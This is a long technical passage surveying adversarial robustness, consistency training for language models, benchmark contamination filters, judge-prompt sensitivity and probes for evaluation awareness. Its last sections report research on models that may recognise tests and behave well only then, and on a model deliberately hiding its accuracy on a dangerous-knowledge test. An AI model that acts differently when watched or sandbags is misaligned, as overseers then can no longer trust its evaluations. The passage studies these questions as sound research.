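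To settle the question for text alone, one could train a matrix on one encoder's embeddings and apply it to both captions before taking the cosine. The text-only part of SugarCrepe++ would be a demanding test, because even NegCLIP passes only 34.7% of the cases with swapped objects, about the rate expected from random scores. The matrix should be trained on one set of words and sentence patterns and tested on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising particular swaps. If CLIP's score rose from 19.7% to well above a third, its text embeddings would contain the roles of the objects, and the original cosine comparison would be losing them. If neither a matrix nor a nonlinear comparison could raise the score, but a retrained encoder could, the original embeddings would not contain the roles in any usable form.

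## Can a model be made robust by keeping similar inputs close together?

The two flight sentences show what goes wrong when a model keeps similar inputs too close together. Most research on adversarial examples addresses the opposite fault, and tries to limit how far the representation moves when the input changes slightly. This has had measurable success for images, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee. Critics reply that the guarantee covers the wrong set of inputs.

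### How a limit on stretching fixes the answer

Let m(x) be a classifier's margin on a picture x, its score for the winning class minus its score for the runner-up. Suppose the gap between any two scores changes by at most K for each unit of L2 distance the picture moves, wherever it starts. (Mathematicians call such a function K-Lipschitz.) Then the answer can't change within the radius

r = m(x) / K

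Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 4.0 and "dog", the runner-up, 2.5, and that K is 3. The margin is 1.5, so r = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Any change shorter than 0.5 lowers the margin by less than 1.5, so "cat" stays ahead. Researchers call r a certified radius because the guarantee covers every change shorter than r, including those made by attacks not yet invented.

A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, is about 2.3/255 per value. The usual test allows 8/255 per value, which is a distance of up to 1.74. The network would need a K of 0.86 or less to certify the answer at that distance. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't help, because K would also be ten times as large.

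The exact K of a deep network is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a safe estimate, but it is often far too high. For the 20 layers in the earlier compounding example, this estimate would be about 190, which would shrink the certified radius here to 0.008.

### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training doesn't compute K. At each step an attack searches for the permitted change δ that raises the network's loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture:

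minimise the average of [ the largest loss(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The resulting network resists known attacks, but there is no proof that a better attack would fail. RobustBench therefore tests its networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) compared the networks in RobustBench's ranking with ordinary classifiers.

| Best robust network | Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Best ordinary classifier |
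|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The fragile WideResNet in the dimension study got no attacked pictures right, so 75% is a large gain. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, though, so progress seems to have slowed. The two leading networks both use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), applied after training, that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their averages. Under one 50-step attack, this method raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 76.4% to 78.2%, so the network already had nearly all of its robustness.

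The best ordinary classifiers differ from the robust ones in more than their training. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related design, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Straighter networks and preserved distances

If bending causes the trouble, training a network to bend less should help. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-18. They replaced relu with a smooth function whose bend the network can adjust, limited how far each layer stretches its input, and penalised what bending remained. Their curvature C is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes, divided by the gradient's own length. For a short step of length s, the loss changes by at most about

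s × ‖gradient‖ × (1 + s C)

A straight network with a steep slope can therefore still be fragile. The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bear this out:

| Training | Curvature | Gradient length | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, L2 attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 70 | 22.0 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| Small gradient | 89 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
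| Low curvature and small gradient | 25 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Removing three quarters of the curvature gained about 2 points, while halving the gradient gained more than 23. The small-gradient network also had less curvature than the ordinary one, but that can't be the main reason for its gain, because the low-curvature network had even less and gained almost nothing. This is evidence against curvature as the main cause of adversarial examples, and it fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Curvature matters more over longer steps, as the formula predicts. Adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points against attacks of size 0.1 and 4.6 points against attacks of size 0.2.

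These attacks are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.1 is less than half a brightness step per value, so the 63.4% is weak evidence of how the network would do on RobustBench. The method also doesn't cover attention layers.

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2025), in *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness*, tried to preserve distances instead of just limiting them. To the usual loss they added a penalty for every pair of training pictures from the same class:

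( d(x_i, x_j) − d(h(x_i), h(x_j)) )²

The network may move whole classes apart but should keep the arrangement inside each class. A map that preserves all distances has K = 1. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Beshkov and colleagues report that robustness to the fast gradient sign method rose markedly as they increased the penalty's weight. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.8% without the penalty to 86.8% with a light one. With heavier penalties it fell to 79.3%, then to 25.4% at the heaviest setting.

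An attack moves an input from one class to another, and the guarantee doesn't cover this because the penalty doesn't constrain distances between classes. In toy examples, the trained networks preserved distances everywhere except near the class boundaries. The test was also weak, since a one-step attack can fail merely because the slope at the starting point sends it in the wrong direction, as Kim and colleagues saw in vision transformers.

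Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) also report gains from a nearly opposite method. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, they trained small networks one layer at a time to make each class compact relative to the distances between classes. These networks resisted the one-step attack and random noise better than a network of the same shape with ordinary training. If compressing a class and preserving the distances within it both help, the gains may not come from preserving distances.

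### No single radius is right

The distance between two pictures that need different answers limits how stable a correct network can be around them. If they are 1 apart, their certified radii (the distances within which the network's answer is guaranteed not to change) can add up to at most 1, since the network would otherwise have to give two answers for any picture within both radii.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that, for some images, a network kept stable within a fixed radius is open to one of two errors, whatever the radius. For a picture x, ε* is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning, a larger change may leave the label the same. A network that is stable only up to ε* can still fail on the larger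 change. A network that is stable beyond ε* is excessively invariant, and must give the wrong answer after the smaller change because its output stays the same when the true label does not.

For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network that is too stable classifies both images as a 3. Yet shifting the original 3 sideways by a pixel or two can change more than 20 pixels while leaving it a 3.

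*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by much the same team, gives an example with a photograph. Replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry changed the picture by an L2 distance of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same picture measured 24.3, so any L2 limit large enough to include the nearly invisible change also includes the strawberry.

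The photograph proves that the measure is poor, but not that today's robust ImageNet networks are too invariant. These networks are meant to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, which amount to an L2 distance of at most 6.1. Such changes are too small to replace a tennis ball with a strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off isn't yet visible on such tasks, but they expect it to appear once networks become much more robust.

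### Asking people what the changed digits show

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task with networks robust to large changes. For each digit, a program searched the training images for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the original to look more like that image, within a set limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the picture agreed on a new label.

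For the digits that people gave a new label, the table also shows how often two classifiers gave that same label. Binary-ABS is one of the robust classifiers.

| Permitted change | Label changed for people | Undefended network agrees with people | Binary-ABS agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
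| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, brightening some black pixels from 0 to 0.4 doesn't change the rounded picture. The classifier's output stays the same, even though a person sees a new grey stroke.

A network proven to be stable still mislabeled many altered digits. It was guaranteed to keep the correct answer for 87% of test digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that changing pixels by up to 0.4 never changes which digit an image shows.

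Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks for increasing radii. The more robust a network was to ordinary attacks, the less often it agreed with people about the changed digits. Even training for a radius of 0.2 made a network worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

How robust networks compare with undefended ones depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the digits with a few changed pixels, about the same as two of the robust classifiers, at 56% and 58%. All six classifiers scored between 0% and 5% on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The robust classifiers' few-pixel results are the same in the 2020 paper, but an undefended ResNet-18 there scores 80%. It is well established that robust networks miss real changes of meaning on MNIST, but less certain that they do so more than any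 ordinary network. The series of networks trained for different radii is better evidence for the latter.

The critics' case is also easier to make on MNIST, where a change of 0.4 is nearly half the range from black to white and about 13 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. But the problem also occurs on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports on a network that correctly classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Human volunteers and GPT-4 examined the other 2,629 and judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or made something else appear. If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be about 90%.

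If that estimate is sound, a network that scored 100% on this test would be too invariant. Most of the best network's errors would still be real errors, since its score of 75% is well below 90%.

An overly stable network can still do well on ordinary test pictures, because collections such as MNIST are unusually tidy. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it would hardly do so for handwriting in general. This feature is too robust, unlike the useful but overly fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. It survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, so training for stability rewards its use.

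### In text, a negation is closer than a paraphrase

For sentences, the counterpart of a pixel radius is a limit on edit distance, which fails sooner. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" takes one edit and reverses the advice. Swapping the cities in the flight sentences takes four edits and reverses the journey. But paraphrasing "The doctor postponed the operation" as "Surgery was delayed by his physician" takes six edits. A radius large enough to include that paraphrase would also include both reversals.

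If the rule were applied so strictly that any two sentences one word apart had exactly the same representation, all sentences would have the same representation, because a chain of single-word edits connects any text to any other. The model would be what Jacobsen and colleagues call a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer. No attack could change that answer, but the model would be useless. A limit on stretching can't rule this out, because it restricts the Jacobian's largest singular value but not the smallest, which is 0 when the network ignores some direction completely.

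### Training language models to treat paraphrases alike

Researchers who want stable language models therefore choose the pairs directly instead of drawing a radius. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the general form of the training loss:

loss = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the same prompt x, f is what should match between them, and d is a distance. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), f can be the model's output, hidden states, feedforward activations or attention weights. The two versions are a plain prompt and the same prompt inside extra framing, such as an attempt to get around the model's safety rules.

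Nothing in this loss mentions the right answer, so a constant model minimises it. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this happening. Trained only to give paraphrased questions the same answer, a model that reads medical images learned to say "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added a second term that rewards correct answers:

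loss = consistency loss + λ × accuracy loss

Other projects focus on correct answers from the start. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when questions are reworded in ways that are difficult for models. For the evaluation, each of several paraphrasing models rewrites a question eight times, and a judge model discards rewordings that change the meaning. The strictest score, robust accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers every remaining rewording correctly. A model that got each of eight rewordings right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 66%.

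*RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models on paraphrased questions and reports that small ones become as consistent as much larger ones. It also finds that larger models are generally more consistent even without such training, though gaps remain.

These scores measure whether a model treats equivalent questions alike, but not whether it distinguishes different ones. A model could ignore a "not" added to a question and still do well on both scores. The accuracy term in the medical study helps somewhat, because it penalises a model that answers "Yes" to everything. But it trains the model to separate two similar questions only if the training data contain both, or enough pairs like them.

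A few researchers train on both kinds of pair. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes 2024 work that pulls together the hidden states of paraphrased instructions and pushes apart those of prompts that share an instruction but differ in input and answer. These prompts have much of their wording in common, but may be less alike than a sentence and its negation. PAWS offers the clearest evidence that close pairs can help, since adding such pairs to BERT's training data taught it to use word order. A fair test of consistency training would score each question together with one faithful rewording and one small edit that changes the answer, much as SugarCrepe++ does for captions.

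### Where a better measure would come from

The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Keeping a model's output stable across a region is desirable if every input there has the same right answer, but otherwise it causes errors. Supporters of certified radii can accept this and choose smaller radii, and their critics can accept that the guarantees are worth having within those radii. The region therefore has to depend on the task, and it remains an open question who or what would set its boundaries.

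The simplest answer is to choose a small radius, but the MNIST networks trained for small radii also became too invariant to larger changes. Another option is to train on changes known to be harmless. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits as well as attacking them, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network. People can also label close pairs directly, as they did for PAWS, but only for a tiny share of all possible sentences.

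*Hallucination-R1* uses a language model to judge whether a rewording keeps the meaning. It compares several judge models and finds that they largely agree, so the result depends less on which judge is used. But the judges could all make the same mistakes. Checking for this would require comparing their verdicts with human ones, including on rewordings that add a negation or swap who does what to whom.

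Tramèr and colleagues argue that building a distance that always places pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits is as hard as classifying the digits. With such a distance, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every picture, by choosing the nearest example.

This holds for a perfect measure that covers all inputs. Training needs only enough pairs that someone can reliably label as the same or different. Labelling a pair of questions this way is often easier than answering them. A person who doesn't know the capital of Australia can still tell that "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" mean the same thing, and that "What is the capital of Austria?" is a different question. This advantage is smaller for photographs, because deciding whether two pictures show the same kind of animal usually means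 recognising the animal in each.

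## What tests built from surface features can show

People can't label the hundreds of millions of texts in a training corpus by meaning, so researchers who build tests for language models often rely on surface features such as shared runs of words, a similarity cutoff or the layout of a prompt. They use these features to keep test questions out of training data, to check that a reworded question still has the same meaning, and to collect examples of a property they want to detect. Each use assumes that the surface feature is correlated with what the researchers want to identify.

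### What an overlap filter lets through

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures how well a model handles new problems only if the model did not train on those questions. Developers therefore search the training data for copies of the questions and delete them, a step called decontamination. The GPT-3 filter checked for any run of 13 words shared by a training text and a test question, and the GPT-4 filter checked for shared runs of 50 characters.

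These filters miss most semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent in content to a test item but written differently. MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". Even a verbatim copy of this ten-word sentence is too short to contain a run of 13 words, so any match would have to come from the code. The benchmark's solution uses a stack, but one training set contains a solution to the same task that uses recursion. Another MBPP exercise is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and its duplicate is a short piece of code with the instruction in Chinese.

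Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such duplicates in the data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what they train it on. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a harder version of the same problem qualifies. The search had four steps:

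1. Compute an embedding for every text in a 1% sample of the pretraining data and in all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each test item with every training text, and keep the top 0.1%.
3. From each of five training datasets, take the 100 closest of these texts or a random 100, and have a language model judge whether each is a duplicate.
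4. Have a stronger model recheck the pairs that the first one accepted.

The judge is necessary because two inputs can have a high cosine similarity without meaning the same thing. Almost none of the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 programming competition problems in the second benchmark, CodeForces.

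### How far to trust the judge

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 16.5% of such pairs in MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge misses duplicates more often than it wrongly accepts other pairs, and because the search examines only a limited set of candidates.

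This is convincing for MBPP but less certain for CodeForces. A test item counts as contaminated if the judge accepts even one of 100 candidates as a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates and its errors were independent, 63% of the items without any duplicate would still count as contaminated. Such errors can't explain the MBPP result, because the closest training text alone was a duplicate for about 90% of the exercises. In CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, and the figure rises to 75.9% only when the search covers 100 candidates per dataset. A false-acceptance rate of about 1% would be enough to produce that whole rise. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled set, but that is too few pairs to rule out a rate of 1%.

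The recheck by the stronger model should remove many false matches, and some of the published pairs are clearly the same problem. In one test problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes of different tastiness. The training data contain a slightly reworded version of the same game, with the same players, cakes and numerical limits.

### How many duplicates the filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. Scaled to 10,000 pairs from each benchmark, the filters would remove these numbers:

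| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50 shared characters | 652 | 27 |
| GPT-3: 13 shared words | 609 | 10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 583 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 78 | 4 |
| All methods tested, combined | 1,087 | 57 |

The best single filter removes about 650 of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together remove about 1,090, which leaves more than 8,900 in the training data. If the first three filters caught different pairs, they would remove 1,844, so they must often catch the same ones. Adding another filter of this kind therefore removes fewer further pairs than that filter would remove by itself.

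The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated the data, which probably removed the easiest copies to catch before the search began. On raw data, the same filters would remove a larger share.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. They have since corrected this. An exact-match search for the puzzles would have found these copies, so the developers missed them because of how they applied the filter, not because surface matching couldn't detect them.

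### Does training on duplicates raise scores?

A duplicate in the training data matters only if it changes the test result. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries generated from logical trees of clues. The researchers made duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing the clues about the innocent suspect.

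For comparison, they also trained the model on near neighbours, the non-duplicate training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the test items. The table shows accuracy in percent, listing first the half of the test items whose duplicates the model had trained on.

| Training material | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
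| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Near neighbours | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and they helped equally on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training set. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles made almost no difference, but puzzles that the researchers also reordered and moved to new subject matter lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP exercises is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the two scores are independent, the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors.

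Training on near neighbours produced no clear gain on any benchmark and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication and that a similar topic is not enough. But the neighbours for MuSR were not very near. Their highest cosine similarity with any training text was about 0.4, and a manual check found no mysteries of this type in the data. The MuSR result therefore compares training on MuSR-like mysteries with training on none.

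To a model facing an unseen mystery, a duplicate of a different mystery is another example of the same kind of puzzle. The equal gains on both halves suggest that the model learned how such puzzles work rather than who is guilty in a particular one. Training on fresh mysteries from the same generator, none of which duplicates a test item, would test this. If they worked equally well, even a perfect filter for semantic duplicates would not remove the advantage. Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions, since accuracy reached only about 82% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them.

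Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is mixed. After training on MuSR duplicates, the model did no better on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. But it scores about 28% there, and guessing would score 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on a related benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so that gain doesn't look shallow.

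The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplicates. About 40% of the training texts in the top 0.1% for an MBPP exercise were duplicates of it, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than without the duplicates by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Olmo 3 showed no such difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

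The proportion of duplicates is realistic for a single test item, but one training example in 20 in this experiment is a murder mystery. The estimate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts may also be too high. If it held for each of MBPP's 257 test exercises, about a tenth of all training texts would duplicate some exercise, unless many of them duplicate several. The experiments show that training on such material can raise the scores of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by ten points or more. They don't show how much it raises the scores of leading models, because their developers don't publish the training data.

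### Tests that vary the wording

Another way to deal with leaked questions is to change them before every test. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) does this for text embedding models. The usual benchmark score is the rank correlation between a model's cosine similarities for sentence pairs and human ratings of those pairs, multiplied by 100. In PTEB, a language model first paraphrases the sentences, and the process runs six times with different random seeds.

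Frank and Afli compared three paraphrasers by how well they kept the meaning, how much they changed the wording, and how fast they ran. A language model rated meaning from 0 to 5, after Frank and Afli had checked its ratings against human ones. The winner, Gemma 3 27B, changed the wording most, with an edit distance of 0.81 relative to sentence length, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 for the others, but its average rating for meaning, 4.26, was the lowest of the three. Gemma was also the model that rated meaning, but three other judges gave its paraphrases similarly high ratings, between 4.22 and 4.68.

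On average, five embedding models scored 3.9 points lower on the paraphrased sentences than on the originals. The average drop per model ranged from 1.7 to 5.1 points, and on one of the nine datasets the average drop exceeded 10 points. The models' ranking by average score stayed the same, so someone using the benchmark only to choose among them would have made the same choice.

A drop could mean that the models depend on wording, but it could also occur because the human ratings belong to the original pairs and the paraphrases may have slightly different meanings. If the true similarities of the new pairs had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the old ratings, a perfect embedding model would score 95 instead of 100. New human ratings for a sample of the paraphrased pairs would show how much of the 3.9-point drop comes from changes in meaning.

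### What an unchanged score proves

An unchanged score is harder to interpret than a drop, particularly if the researcher selected the paraphrases with a similarity cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80 on the cosine of word counts, the flight sentence with its cities swapped passes as a paraphrase, while the faithful rewording with "NYC" fails. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer to every sentence that passed, so it would get a perfect stability score despite getting the direction of travel wrong for one sentence in each swapped pair.

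Replacing word counts with learned embeddings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since many encoders place a caption with swapped objects closer to the original than they place a faithful rewording. The cutoff also discards the rewordings that the encoder places farthest from the original, which are the ones most likely to reveal a weakness. If the encoder used for selection resembles the model under test, the test contains mostly rewordings that the model would handle well anyway.

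An unchanged score shows that the model is stable within the range the cutoff allows. The test also needs small edits that should change the answer, as a test of consistency training does. Frank and Afli's procedure is less exposed to this bias because they rewarded large changes in wording and had a judge rate the meaning. However, it includes no edits that reverse the meaning.

### Rewording the instructions to a judge

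Researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, so the wording of the grading instructions can affect many results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models as judges on 33 combinations of dataset and grading task. Each combination had five prompts, an original and four rewordings, so testing every model on every prompt gave 825 conditions (33 × 5 × 5).

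Subasic and colleagues found an average embedding similarity of 0.93 between reworded versions of a prompt, above a common cutoff of 0.80, but an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.38. Three language models rated the prompts 79% to 84% similar, and people scored the extent to which two prompts required the same task at 76 out of 100.

They measured agreement between the verdicts under different prompts with kappa, which corrects for chance:

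κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two prompts give the same verdict on 80% of answers, and chance would produce 50%, then kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Five runs with the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89, so random variation in the judges was small. Human graders working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The model judges' kappa was far lower. Subasic and colleagues give an overall figure of 0.24 in their text, while the averages in their breakdown by task come to 0.40.

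The results depended on the task. Kappa averaged 0.69 for judging whether an answer was faithful to a source, but 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue. One model, GPT-oss-120B, reached 0.85 when it graded answers against a known correct one. So a judge can be fairly stable when its task is checkable, but comparing two models using one prompt that asks for a general impression is riskier.

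Embedding similarity did not predict which rewordings would agree. Its correlation with kappa was −0.11, which is not statistically significant. But nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, which limited how much they could predict. Pairs in this narrow range had kappas from 0 to 0.7, so passing the cutoff did not guarantee agreement.

Some disagreement may also be correct. One prompt asks "Is the response understandable?", while its rewording asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation might deserve a yes to the first and a no to the second. But the human graders saw the same small differences and agreed much more often, so these differences can't account for the whole gap. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several prompts. Using all five costs five times as much as using one, but their selective version achieves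 86% of the improvement at about twice the cost of one.

### When the format gives the answer away

In the third use, researchers train a probe to tell apart examples of two situations and treat its success as evidence that the model represents the difference. But the probe can succeed just as well by detecting surface features that differ between the two sets of examples.

This problem has arisen in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and concluded that the model represents the distinction internally. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary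 one, so guessing yields 0.5. Their preferred probe reached 0.816, while prompt length alone reached 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they rule out simple surface cues.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied a prompt's format separately from whether it was a test. It used test questions from standard benchmarks and length-matched ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. A language model then rewrote some of the users' prompts in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as test prompts in a casual format. The probes read the last token's representation in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations.

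| Source and format of the prompt | Probe with ordinary training | Probe with paired formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark source, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark source, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User's prompt, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User's prompt, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had trained only on the first and third kinds of prompt, and it looks nearly perfect on those. Across all four kinds, weighted equally, it is right 51% of the time. It labeled almost no prompts as evaluations when they had a formal, academic tone but lacked the benchmark layout, so it was responding to layout rather than style. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds, the false alarm rate on reformatted user prompts fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

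That improvement is better evidence of the format problem than of a real representation of evaluation. Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four datasets it had been trained on. A single opening line of dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test, yet the probe classified every one as a test. It may have learned to detect the dialogue benchmark itself. The label on the reformatted prompts is also debatable, because a user's question with four answer options looks like an exam question to most people.

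Her criticism applies only partly to Nguyen and colleagues. In one of their example training pairs, both versions ask whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, offer the same two options, and differ only in whether the answer is A or B, so format can't separate them. But their further tests of the probe compared benchmarks with real user queries, where format could help tell the two apart, and they noticed that the prompts the probe labelled as tests often had more structure. The baselines for length and special characters each cover only one surface cue. Adding the probe's direction to the model's representations recovered less than 5% of the accuracy that the model was deliberately hiding on a test of dangerous knowledge, so it had little effect on the behaviour that makes the question important.

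The largest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found evidence for both views. It tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the models classified conversations as tests or ordinary use, the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, which control for format, the best was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Probes did much better. One trained on original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of other prompts from the same dataset, although the rewriting had reduced one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

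The model's answers can thus depend on wording even when its representations still separate the two groups. It is less clear what the representations separate, since a rewrite that preserves meaning also preserves the topic, and the two groups may differ in topic. Beyond probing, Nayan and colleagues added the direction to the representations at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions of the same size had no such effect. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, whatever it represents. A stricter test would train a paired probe on some sources and test it on different ones, with both formats present in each.

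Probes for contamination face the same difficulty, because looking inside a model doesn't protect against surface confounds if the two sets of examples already differ on the surface. If the items a model has seen are older than those it hasn't, a classifier can separate them by topic and vocabulary without access to the model. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) designed a probe that corrects for surface differences and tried it on six comparisons in small open models. The correction was larger when the two sets of items differed more on the surface (correlation 0.87). The p-value of his one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once he included the uncertainty in the correction.

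### The case for surface tests

Surface measures remain useful because they don't depend on the model under test. Two researchers who count shared runs of 13 words in the same texts get the same number, even years apart. The results of an embedding search depend on the embedding model, and a judge may give different verdicts after an update or, as the prompt study shows, after a change in its instructions. But researchers have to specify the method exactly. Braun notes that the contamination studies of GPT-3 and C4, a large web corpus, can't be compared directly because they used different run lengths and cleaned the text differently.

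Searching for overlapping strings also takes far less computation than embedding the data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight specialised processors to embed a sample that included 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that speed, the full data would take roughly 200 days on the same processors, which a large company could afford but few outside researchers could. Braun points out that overlap search is also the only common method that identifies which documents leaked. However, it requires the training data, which most developers don't release.

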